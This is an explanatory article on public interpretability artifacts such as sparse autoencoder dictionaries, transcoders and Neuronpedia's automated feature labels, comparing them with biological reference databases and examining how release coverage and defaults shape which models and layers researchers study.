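# Shared Interpretability Artifacts as Research Infrastructure: Public Dictionaries, Transcoders and Feature Labels, and How They Fail

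## What are shared interpretability artifacts, and how are they used?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside neural networks. Researchers want to explain how a language model gets from a prompt to an answer, well enough to predict or change what the model does. Many of them download shared artifacts instead of building their own tools. These artifacts are dictionaries, transcoders, labels and software libraries that one group has released for others to reuse. Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Fudan University and several individual researchers have published them for open models, whose weights anyone can download. Neuronpedia, a public website, lets users search more than 50 million parts of these artifacts.

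Shared artifacts are attractive mainly because they save work. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) released its dictionaries partly so that other groups would not have to repeat the training. However, a finding based on a shared artifact can depend on a long series of choices that the person reporting it did not make.

### Activations, neurons and dictionaries

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called activations. In Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, each list has 4,096 entries. The two main parts of a layer are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's numbers separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which carries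 the model's state from layer to layer.

Interpreting activations by looking at individual neurons, the single units of a network, mostly fails. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each seems to respond to several kinds of feature. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from layer 16 of Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family. Neuron 331 responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and neuron 543 responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

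A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis. As He and colleagues describe it, a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, it has more features than the space has dimensions, and only a few features are active at any moment. Features therefore have to share neurons. He and colleagues acknowledge counterexamples but treat the hypothesis as a useful framework.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a small network, separate from the language model, that rewrites an activation vector $x$ in two steps:

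$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, multiplies $x$ by a matrix, adds an offset and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. Its output $f(x)$ has one entry for each latent (a learned unit of the SAE), which is that latent's activation on the token. The decoder, on the right, rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each column is the direction of one latent, and together the columns form the dictionary. The dictionary's width is its number of latents, usually many times the number of entries in $x$.

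During training the SAE has to keep two quantities low at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each latent active on the token. The L0 is the average number of active latents per token. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread every activation over thousands of latents, and no single direction would need to correspond to anything a person could recognise.

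McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) give this version of the loss in *Gemma Scope 2*, the paper behind Google DeepMind's current suite. Their $\sigma$ is the JumpReLU, which sets values below each latent's learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In practice they replace the simple count with a penalty on the squared distance from a target L0, which lets them choose roughly how many latents will be active. Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the activations instead (an L1 penalty), and TopK SAEs keep only the $K$ largest activations, so they need no penalty.

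Alibaba's suite for Qwen3-8B includes dictionaries of 64K latents, with either 50 or 100 active on each token. If 50 are active, a researcher can replace a token's 4,096 opaque numbers with a list of those 50 latents and their strengths.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons and found the latents significantly more interpretable on average. It also compared a random set of latents with their best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning, so the dictionary did not merely reproduce the neurons. Many latents may still be unreadable, though, and the reconstruction is never exact. McDougall and colleagues measure how much worse the language model predicts text when they splice the SAE's reconstruction into it, but they note that the field has no agreed measure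 of a good SAE.

The word "feature" can hide part of this uncertainty. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page describes a feature as a detector that lights up when the model recognises a concept. The technical paper more carefully calls the learned directions "latents" and keeps "feature" for the property that the model supposedly represents. Researchers still have to test whether a given latent captures a feature.

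### Transcoders and circuit tracing

An SAE describes a state of the model at one point. Researchers who want to know how one state leads to the next use a transcoder, which has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP, and its training objective is to reproduce that MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert y_{\text{MLP}}(x) - \hat{y}(f(x)) \rVert_2^2$$

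As in an SAE, training also keeps the number of active latents small. A skip transcoder has the same target and adds a direct linear path from input to output:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{skip}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

The extra term is useful because part of what an MLP does is probably close to linear. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can compute that part, which leaves the latents free for the rest. A cross-layer transcoder reads the MLP inputs of all layers and learns to reproduce the MLP outputs of all layers together. This helps when the model spreads one feature over several layers, because separate dictionaries would each capture only a fragment of it.

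Transcoders suit circuit tracing, which tries to follow a computation step by step from the prompt to the predicted word. An MLP separates SAE latents in two successive layers. Because the MLP is nonlinear, the effect of a latent in the first layer on one in the second depends on everything else that is active. A transcoder replaces the MLP with a sparse set of latents. If the researcher then holds the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed, the direct connection between two latents becomes linear. Latent $i$ contributes $f_i\,(e_j \cdot d_i)$ to the input of a later latent $j$, where $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $e_j$ the encoder direction of latent $j$. A program can draw an attribution graph for a prompt, with latents as nodes and these contributions as edges, and prune it to the parts that matter most for one output.

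McDougall and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders give sparser graphs than single-layer ones, and that skip connections help both kinds. Their published curve comes from one prompt on one small model. Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute because the decoder connects every pair of layers, and the number of parameters grows with the square of the depth. Google trained them only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models.

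### One latent, from weights to claim

Latent 15809 in a transcoder for Gemma-3-27B-IT has the label "deception, lying, dishonesty" on Neuronpedia. A safety researcher might look for an entry like this, and several groups contributed to it.

Google made the first choices when it trained Gemma 3 27B and its instruction-tuned version (IT) and released the weights. McDougall's team then decided what text to run through the models and where to record activations. For the base models, they used text similar to the original training data. For the instruction-tuned versions, they took user prompts from two public chat collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had the Gemma models write the replies. To make the dictionaries for the instruction-tuned versions, they continued training the ones they had made for the base models.

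One result is a file named "layer_34_width_262k_l0_small_affine". The name records several more of the trainers' decisions, which were to train a transcoder on layer 34 with 262,144 latents, an L0 in the lowest range (10 to 20 active latents per token) and a skip connection. The index 15809 identifies a latent only within this file. A training run with another seed would number its latents differently and might not learn the same ones.

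Neuronpedia's dashboard for the file covers 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each, about 122 million tokens, from the same two chat collections. For each latent, such a dashboard shows the top-activating examples, which are the passages where the latent is most active, and the words that the latent's direction makes the model more or less likely to produce. Latent 15809 is active on 0.135% of tokens, or about one in 740. The words its direction makes more likely include "deception", "deceiving" and the Hindi word for "lie", while those it makes less likely include forms of "details" in several languages.

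Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, a small language model from Google, wrote the label using a Neuronpedia recipe named "np_acts-logits-general". Neuronpedia's staff chose the labelling model, its instructions and the evidence it would see. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the site's blog, describe many of these settings as "vibes-based". The choices can affect how well a label fits. Another latent, in Neuronpedia's entries for layer 53 of the same model, has the label "for and let loops with j", which looks narrower than the latent itself, since the words it promotes most are the letter j and its counterparts in Arabic, Devanagari and Thai script.

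Another model then scores the label by testing how well it predicts when the latent is active. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined stored scoring runs for GPT-2 small, in which each test used 25 snippets of text. Many labels are never scored. On Neuronpedia, for example, latent 13550 in a layer 31 dictionary has the label "aware of" and the note "No Scores".

Neuronpedia lets visitors search for latents whose labels are similar to a query, or run a passage through the model to see which latents respond most. A label search returns only labelled latents, and ranks them by how similar the query is to the text the labelling model wrote.

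Researchers vary a good deal in what they do with what they find. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), which studies models that grade summaries, looked up 140 latents from its analysis. Neuronpedia had labels for 113 (81%), all written by the same small model. Fifty of the 140 had labels with no evident relation to judging text. *Follow the Features* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, found less information on its four most important latents. Three had no activating examples, and one of those had no label either. The fourth had both, but its examples were mostly spaces before numbers and the apostrophes in words like "Let's", which did not clearly fit the label.

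Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, did the labelling themselves. They wanted to know how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents who is speaking: the default assistant, a persona that it has to play, or a character in a story. On 42,500 samples they found between roughly 12,000 and 31,000 active latents in each of three layers, and their filters reduced these to 108, 225 and 196. To test what a latent does, they steered the model, which means adding the latent's direction to the residual stream:

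$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha \, m_f \, W_{\text{dec}}[f]$$

Here $m_f$ is the latent's highest activation in their data, and $\alpha$ was 2 or −2. A language model compared the steered outputs with ordinary ones and described the change, and the researchers inspected each description by hand before assigning a label. They claim, for example, that amplifying latent 3274 in layer 9 makes the model describe what portraying a persona would feel like when it should be playing the persona.

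This claim rests on steering, which is stronger evidence than a list of examples because it shows an effect on behaviour. It does not depend on a Neuronpedia label, but it does depend on Google's dictionary. Danilov and colleagues used the version with about 65,000 latents and medium L0. Google had trained that version at layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, and the team chose its three layers from those four. They also checked their key findings on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which makes it less likely that the findings are a quirk of one dictionary.

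### What is available in late 2026

Besides Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, the larger public suites include *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team. Qwen-Scope mostly covers base models and relies on in-house data that nobody outside the company can inspect, so *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides another large suite, trained on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and public text.

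| Suite | Source | Models | Places in each layer | Widths | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 at 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoder | 16k to 1M | 10 to 150 |
| Llama Scope | He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B base | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoder | 32K and 128K | About 50 |
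| Qwen-Scope | *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six of them base | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | 50 or 100 |

Gemma Scope 2, which Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B-IT* page dates to December 2025, has two tiers. Every layer of every model has SAEs and transcoders with 16k and 256k latents, at target L0 values of 10 and 100. (The paper's 256k size appears as 262k in file names.) Four layers of each model, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth, have a richer set, with a 64k width and L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. Only the residual stream SAEs go up to a million latents. Google also released runs with different seeds for one combination of width and L0 in this richer set. It trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct several layers at once, on the same four layers.

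Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four places in a layer and two widths. Qwen-Scope has 14 groups of dictionaries, each with one dictionary for every layer of its model. The largest dense model, Qwen3.5-27B, has 64 layers and is the only one of the seven models for which the team used the instruction-tuned version.

Other dictionaries come from companies or individuals and usually cover a single layer. Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, June 2026) lists 14 recent additions to Neuronpedia. Chanin, Adam Karvonen, Bartosz Cywiński and others trained them on models from the Gemma 4, Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. Each addition covers one layer, including the three from Qwen-Scope, so visitors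 to Neuronpedia can browse only layer 31 of Qwen3.5-27B, although Alibaba has released dictionaries for all 64 layers.

Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. On 31 March 2025 it held over four terabytes of data on 11 models, including more than 60 million latents and similar items and more than 50 million explanations (Lin, 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*). By October 2026 it listed 40 models and more than five terabytes of data. It listed 50 million latents in its search, fewer than the 60 million of 2025, but that figure seems to count only searchable latents, so it is not evidence of a decline.

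Most users reach the dictionaries through software libraries. *SAELens*, from Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, can train SAEs and load other people's. Loading one takes a few lines of code, in which the user names a release and a dictionary within it, and the library fetches the file. To get the activations that an SAE needs, many researchers use TransformerLens, a library that loads open models and names the places, called hook points, where a user can read or change their activations. For example, the hook point "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre" is the residual stream just before block 8. SAELens is closely integrated with TransformerLens but also works with other ways of extracting activations. For attribution graphs, researchers can use circuit-tracer, an open-source library from Anthropic.

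Neuronpedia also hosts newer kinds of artifact that don't use a dictionary. One is the natural language autoencoder, a pair of language models. The first turns an activation into text, and the second tries to recover the activation from that text. Lin and Chanin warn that these models can confabulate, meaning they sometimes produce wrong explanations. They have also tried using them as a cheaper way to label SAE latents, and they describe the results as "passable" for some latents and the experiment as "super unscientific".

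The Jacobian lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains that the lens applies a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes in one layer affect a later one, and then the model's own final steps for turning activations into words. When Neuronpedia's staff asked a Qwen model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens ranked "spiders" first, although the word was not in the question. By July 2026, Neuronpedia offered ready-made lenses for 36 models.

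### Tools as infrastructure

Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder gave an influential account of infrastructure in 1996, in a study of a computer system shared by biologists who worked on a nematode worm. They considered a tool to be infrastructure if people build other work on it without examining it each time, and notice it mainly when it breaks.

Public dictionaries and labels now fit this description fairly well. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), a study of six models, took its main SAEs, activating tokens and labels from public releases. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used standard models, SAEs and labels to audit "the interpretability stack practitioners actually use".

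The faults found so far suggest that people rarely check the underlying software and files. In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, software that reads and changes activations at 34 standard hook points. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports that the team compared its outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models and found several cases where the other engines were wrong. The instructions for Gemma Scope 2 contain smaller errors. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page on Hugging Face, which hosts the files, at one point attributes the dictionaries to the 270M model. Its sample code specifies layer 12 from the four-layer set, but the four layers for the 4B model are 9, 17, 22 and 29. Layer 12 is in the set for the 270M model, so someone probably copied the text from one page to the other.

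## How do biological reference databases compare with feature dictionaries?

Biologists have shared reference data since the 1960s and have published a good deal about how they go wrong. Most of the data are sequences. A DNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, which biologists write as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Genes are stretches of that string, and many of them encode a protein, which is a chain of amino acids. Biologists can't tell what a gene does from the string alone, so they add annotations that give the genes' locations and functions. Bouadjenek, Verspoor and Zobel (2017), in *Literature consistency of bioinformatics sequence databases is effective for assessing record quality*, call annotations a "reading guide" to the sequence. Labels serve much the same purpose for latents.

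### GenBank, an archive

GenBank began in 1979 as a sequence library that Walter Goad set up at Los Alamos, and took its present name in 1982. *The Experimenter's Museum* (Strasser, 2011), a history of its founding, describes debates about who should get credit for the data and whether anyone could own them. Margaret Dayhoff, who compiled an earlier collection of protein sequences, had copyrighted the data that researchers sent in, and many of those researchers objected.

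At first GenBank worked more like a curated database. Staff typed in sequences and annotations from figures in journal articles, and they soon fell behind. Cinkosky, Fickett and colleagues report in *Electronic Data Publishing in GenBank* that in 1984 a sequence took more than a year on average to get from publication into the database, at a cost of about $10 per base. Some data never arrived, because journals were short of space and authors left out stretches they considered uninteresting.

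The staff therefore asked researchers to submit sequences directly and to stay responsible for them. Many journal editors agreed to require a submission before publishing a paper about the data. By 1990 GenBank was processing ten times as much sequence, in two weeks on average and for about ten cents per base. The journals' rule also helped make GenBank a shared standard, since biologists who wanted to publish had to use it.

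The drawback of this arrangement is that only submitters, who own their records, can correct them; the archive also keeps duplicates (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, 2022, *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*). GenBank exchanges data daily with partner archives in Europe and Japan. Its October 2026 release contains more than 60 trillion bases in over 6.6 billion records, according to NCBI's news page *Introducing the dbGaP Study Registration System* (2026).

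Hugging Face is the closest equivalent to GenBank for dictionaries. Trainers upload their weights there and write their own documentation, so if Google's page for the 4B model gives the wrong layer in its sample code, Google has to fix it. GenBank is stricter about format. Every record has a header with a unique accession number, the source organism and related publications, followed by the annotations and the sequence. GenBank's software also checks submissions for biological mistakes, such as a "stop" signal in the middle of a coding region. Hugging Face has no common format for dictionaries, so libraries like SAELens have to handle each release's conventions. A similar check on upload could run a dictionary on standard text and compare its L0 with the advertised value.

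### RefSeq, Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL

RefSeq is the curated counterpart of GenBank. The National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), the US government body that runs both, set it up around 2000. *Locus Reference Genomic sequences* explains that RefSeq was needed because, for some genes, the sequence everyone used predated modern sequencing machines and was often less reliable outside its coding regions. RefSeq's staff select good sequences from the archives, merge duplicates into one record and re-annotate the result with their own software. The staff can correct these records because the submitters don't own them.

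A person may not have checked every record in a curated database. RefSeq held 645 million records in August 2026. *Complete de novo assembly and re-annotation of the zebrafish genome* reports that about 57% of the protein-coding genes in zebrafish, a well-studied animal, had at least one transcript (the RNA copy of a gene) from RefSeq's curated series. Software predicted the other gene models. After more than 20 years of work on that series, with both manual and automated checks, curators had fully reviewed 44% of its protein-coding transcripts.

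*UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) traces the protein database Swiss-Prot back to Dayhoff's *Atlas of Protein Sequence and Structure*, first published in 1965. In 1984, Amos Bairoch received a computer tape of a database descended from the *Atlas*. He converted and enriched its records and released Swiss-Prot on 21 July 1986. Expert curators read the literature and write or approve every Swiss-Prot entry.

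Swiss-Prot's curators couldn't keep pace with sequencing. TrEMBL, which dates from 1996, holds the proteins they haven't reviewed, with annotations written by software. It merged with Swiss-Prot in 2003 to form the UniProt Knowledgebase (UniProtKB). *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites* counts 573,661 Swiss-Prot entries in June 2025. UniProtKB as a whole had about 200 million entries in January 2026, so curators had reviewed roughly one in 350.

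Most annotation in TrEMBL is transferred from other proteins. Software assigns a new protein to a family by its sequence, and a rule then copies to it what experiments have established about some members of that family. Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024) report in *UniProt* that ProtNLM, a language model from Google Research, has also named more than 28 million proteins previously listed as "uncharacterized". Protein descriptions are short, like latent labels. Kunin and Ouzounis (2005) found in *Clustering the annotation space of proteins* that Swiss-Prot's descriptions averaged seven words.

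TrEMBL is therefore the closest match for Neuronpedia's labels. Neuronpedia and UniProtKB both record where a statement came from. Neuronpedia names the labelling model and the recipe, while UniProtKB lets a reader trace each statement to a paper, a transfer rule or an algorithm, as *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* describes. Neuronpedia lacks an equivalent of Swiss-Prot, which would be a large set of labels that expert editors have reviewed and continue to maintain. Some teams, such as Danilov and colleagues, check labels by hand, but their corrections mostly appear only in their papers.

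Curators also decide what is easy to find. During 2025 and 2026, UniProt cut its main database down to reviewed entries, proteins from selected reference organisms and a few other groups. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder counted 125.9 million entries that had left the main database in 2025, and another 58.8 million due to leave. UniProt planned to keep 22.6% of the entries counted for archaea, a group of single-celled organisms that includes many known only from environmental samples. The sequences all remain in a separate archive, UniParc, but a standard search no longer returns them. Neuronpedia similarly limits what visitors can easily find when it displays one layer of a suite that covers 64.

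### The reference genome and the Gene Ontology

The human reference genome is a single agreed sequence for each human chromosome. The Human Genome Project, which US agencies began to discuss in 1986, published a draft in 2001. The sequence combines DNA from several people, so it is neither one person's genome nor a standard of health. Biologists use it mainly as a coordinate system. A laboratory that finds an unusual base in a patient reports its position and how it differs from the reference, so that other laboratories can look up the same position.

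Genomic coordinates are useless without the accession number and version of the sequence they refer to. The gene *COL1A1*, for example, occupies bases 13535609 to 13553152 on the reverse strand of one RefSeq sequence. Placing other data on the coordinates also takes some judgement. RefSeq's transcripts can differ from the genome, so software has to align them. *The UCSC Genome Browser database* notes that two institutions' alignments differ slightly, and the browser shows both so that users can compare them.

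Hook points are a fairly good counterpart to genome coordinates, since each name refers to the same place for everyone who loads the same model in TransformerLens. Latent indices are a poor one, because every dictionary has its own numbering. A researcher can compare directions to find a latent's closest match in a second dictionary, but that match may not be good. There is also no reference dictionary that people could map all the others to. A full address for a latent must therefore include the model, the hook point, the exact file and the index.

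The Gene Ontology standardises words instead of positions, using a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of defined terms for what genes and their products do. Leonelli and Ankeny, in *Re-Thinking Organisms*, trace it to the late 1990s, when curators of the fruit fly, mouse and yeast databases wanted users to be able to compare findings across species. The databases for the worm *C. elegans* and the plant *Arabidopsis* joined in 2001, and the vocabulary now covers hundreds of species. Rigden and Fernández (2025), in *The 2026 Nucleic Acids Research database issue*, list it among biology's foundational databases.

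Journals again helped to spread the standard. *Plant Physiology*, for example, made authors submit their data to the *Arabidopsis* database, tagged with the curators' terms. Leonelli and Ankeny argue that curators have gained influence over biology because researchers come to prefer the database's terms to their own. One of their examples is "gametogenesis", which was originally defined as "generation, maintenance, and proliferation of gametes". That definition was written with animals in mind, while botanists used the word for the development of the plant stage that produces gametes. At least three curators worked on the problem. They rewrote the definition, added a separate term for plants and later renamed the original "gamete generation". Leonelli and Ankeny conclude that these changes also affected how animal biologists talked about the process. Few experimental biologists had helped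 build such vocabularies, partly because it took so much time and expertise.

Latent labels have no such vocabulary. The labelling model writes whatever phrase seems to fit, so one latent may get the label "deception, lying, dishonesty" while a similar latent in another model gets a different one. Neuronpedia's search by similarity of meaning helps, but it can't guarantee a complete list of latents on a topic. Fixed terms would make it easier to count and compare latents across models, but someone would have to decide in advance which properties models represent, which is largely what researchers are trying to find out.

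| Biological resource | What it provides | Nearest counterpart | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenBank | Sequences as submitted | Dictionary weights on Hugging Face | No common record format |
| RefSeq | A maintained reference record for each molecule | A suite from one team, such as Gemma Scope 2 | Several dictionaries for the same place, none of them the reference |
| Swiss-Prot | Protein entries reviewed by experts | Labels checked by hand for single papers | No shared, maintained collection |
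| TrEMBL | Annotation written by software | Neuronpedia's labels | No transfer from experimentally studied relatives |
| Human reference genome | Shared coordinates | Hook points and latent indices | Separate numbering in every dictionary |
| Gene Ontology | Defined terms | None | Labels are free text |

### Where the comparison fails

A laboratory that doubts a RefSeq sequence can read the DNA again and an editor can correct the record to match, but a feature dictionary may have no unique right answer to correct it towards. Training with another seed or width can give a different set of latents that works about as well. Researchers can show that a dictionary reconstructs poorly or that a label predicts badly, but this leaves interpretability at a serious disadvantage, because no measurement could establish that one dictionary is the correct one. The contrast is weaker for annotations than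 for sequences. Goudey and colleagues point to large differences between the results of annotation programs run on the same genome, and to strong disagreement among expert annotators about protein function.

Genomes also last much longer than models. Human DNA will hardly have changed in fifty years, so annotations made over decades can stay useful. Neuronpedia was adding dictionaries for Gemma 4 about six months after Google released those for Gemma 3. Editors who reviewed Gemma 3's labels at the pace of RefSeq's zebrafish team would finish long after most researchers had moved on to newer models. Fast turnover makes expert curation harder to justify, although it also limits how long a wrong label stays in use. Some models do stay in use for years, such as GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019 and still appears in papers from 2026.

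Interpretability researchers have better access to what they study than biologists do. Anyone with a model's weights can record every activation on any text, change one latent and see the effect within seconds. Danilov and colleagues tested about 500 latents by steering for a single paper. Experiments on proteins are slow, and in *Solving the Problem*, Klimke, O'Donovan and colleagues (2011) already described a "diminishing percentage" of gene functions determined by experiment. Interpretability researchers could therefore test many doubtful labels directly, where a biologist would have to rely on inference. But nobody can run a model on every possible text, and a latent that looks specific in 122 million tokens of chat may respond to something else in computer code.

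Labels are also easy to replace. If a better labelling model comes out, Neuronpedia can relabel a whole dictionary without waiting for a curator. UniProt can also add annotations in bulk, and one recent update to its rule-learning software produced almost 120 million new predictions. It is harder to know whether the new annotations are better. Bateman and colleagues describe a public challenge in which UniProt asked outside groups to predict where proteins bind metals and supplied a test set of a million proteins. Every set of predictions contained many false positives. Relabelling a dictionary is an advantage only if someone runs a comparable test on the new labels.

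Common descent also sets protein databases apart from feature dictionaries. Strasser argues that GenBank joined experimental science to the older tradition of natural history, in which people learn by collecting and comparing specimens. Comparing proteins is informative because similar sequences usually come from a shared ancestor and often have similar functions. TrEMBL can therefore copy annotations within a protein family, but this can also spread a mistake about one protein to its relatives. Neuronpedia's labelling models mostly work from each latent's own examples and promoted words, so one wrong label doesn't automatically produce others. But one small model may write millions of labels from the same instructions, and any systematic error it makes will recur across them.

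Biology's experience is therefore most useful as a source of mechanisms to look for and arrangements to try. Conferences could, for instance, require papers to give the full address of every latent they discuss, much as journals once required GenBank submissions. Biology can't provide an estimate of how many latent labels are wrong. An error rate for protein annotations depends on how software transfers them between related proteins, how many proteins biologists have studied in the laboratory, and what the checkers count as a mistake. None of these applies to labels that a language model writes by summarising a few dozen snippets of text, so error rates for those labels have to come from tests on the latents themselves.

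## How do released models and default settings steer what gets studied?

The coverage of public dictionaries determines which models, layers and places within a layer a researcher can study without training anything. Default settings affect which of several dictionaries most people load, and therefore the width and L0 their results are based on.

### Coverage

*RepBench* (2026) studied how twelve language models, including Gemma 4 at 12B and 31B, represent the abilities that benchmarks test. Because SAE coverage was limited, the team could read the same abilities from SAE latents only in Gemma-2-9B-IT, a model from 2024, and only at three of its layers. Google trained its first Gemma Scope suite on Gemma 2 and the second on Gemma 3, so neither fitted the newer models. Smaller releases fill part of the gap. For example, *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, one user's project on Hugging Face, offers residual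 stream dictionaries of 49,152 latents for a small Gemma 4 model.

No one seems to have published a count of the models and suites that interpretability papers use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, sorted them by dictionary design, use of the latents, and purpose. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, recorded each study's technique, model architecture and model size, and whether its code was open. Neither paper classified studies by the suite they used.

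As a rough measure, an arXiv search on 6 December 2026 for papers using "canonical" Gemma Scope SAEs gave ten results, five of them from 2026. Those five include *RepBench* and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Of the other three, *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* studies controlling a model's safety behaviour through latents, *When Safety Speaks a Language* studies how safety and language identity overlap inside multilingual models, and *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes an alternative to SAEs.

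| Paper | Gemma models with SAEs | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RepBench* | Gemma-2-9B-IT | 9, 20, 31 | 16k |
| *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* | Gemma-3-27B, 12B and 1B | All | 16k |
| *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* | Gemma-2-9B-it, Gemma-2-2B-it | 20 (9B), 12 (2B) | 16k (9B) |
| *When Safety Speaks a Language* | Gemma-2-9B-IT | All 42 | 16k |
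| *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* | Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 16k |

Four of the five papers used Gemma 2, although Gemma Scope 2 had been available since December 2025. Three also included Llama-3.1-8B, which has its own large public suite. The search can't show how common Gemma is in the field, because it looked for Gemma Scope by name and for "canonical", a label from the 2024 suite's entries in SAELens. It is better evidence of how people use the suite once they have chosen it. All five papers relied on 16k dictionaries, the smallest standard width.

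Coverage can also affect a study's method. *When Safety Speaks a Language* examined all 42 layers of an instruction-tuned model, but Google had released dictionaries for only a few layers of that version. The study therefore used the base model's dictionaries, citing earlier evidence that they transfer well. This was reasonable, but a more complete release would have made it unnecessary to assume that they transfer.

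Some layers get much more attention than others. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, tested Gemma Scope only at the layers that Google had released in many widths: 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model, and 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. *RepBench* used the same three layers of the 9B model. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B also appears in two of the five papers above, in SAELens's sample code, and in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which compares dictionary widths. Researchers might have picked it anyway, because it is near the middle of a model with 26 layers. But the choice of layer can change a study's conclusion. One of *SAEBench*'s tests measures how well researchers can use an SAE to make a model forget selected knowledge. Dictionaries from the last of the three layers scored close to zero at every width in both models, so a team that tested only that layer would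 have concluded that SAEs were useless for the task.

Researchers who develop new methods have a further reason to stay with the covered models, because they need baselines to compare against. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope as baselines and studied three models those suites cover, Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B. A group that trains a new kind of dictionary on a model with no public suite has to train the baseline as well.

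Software support probably adds to this concentration. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* had to apply Llama Scope's activation thresholds and normalisation in its own code because the version of SAELens it used did not do so automatically. Leaving out any of these steps produced meaningless activations. A newcomer who got such results might well switch from Llama Scope to a suite that loads correctly with three lines of code.

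Teaching materials pass these choices on to new researchers. ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety research, used the 2024 Gemma Scope dictionaries in its exercises. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* said the course would switch to the new suite. If students keep using the models they learned on, the switch could move more research to Gemma 3 than the release alone would.

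### A similar concentration in biology

Biologists have measured how unevenly they study human genes and proteins. *Too Many Roads Not Taken*, a 2011 *Nature* commentary by Aled Edwards and colleagues, examined publication patterns for several protein families, including kinases and nuclear receptors. It reported that about three quarters of protein research still focused on the 10% of proteins known before the human genome was mapped, although genetics had since linked many others to disease.

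Edwards and colleagues considered tools an important part of the explanation. Among the nuclear receptors, most research went to those with good chemical probes, which are small molecules that bind to a particular protein and change what it does. Causation can run in both directions, though, because chemists are more likely to make a probe for a protein that people already find interesting.

In *Large-Scale Investigation of the Reasons Why Potentially Important Genes Are Ignored*, Thomas Stoeger and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how many papers there were on each human gene from its chemical, physical and biological properties, such as its length and how strongly cells express it. A small set of properties explained much of the variation in that number, especially when combined with what was known about related genes in model organisms. The same information helped to predict when a gene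 was first reported and how much US federal funding went to research on it. They argue that these properties had made some genes easier to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s.

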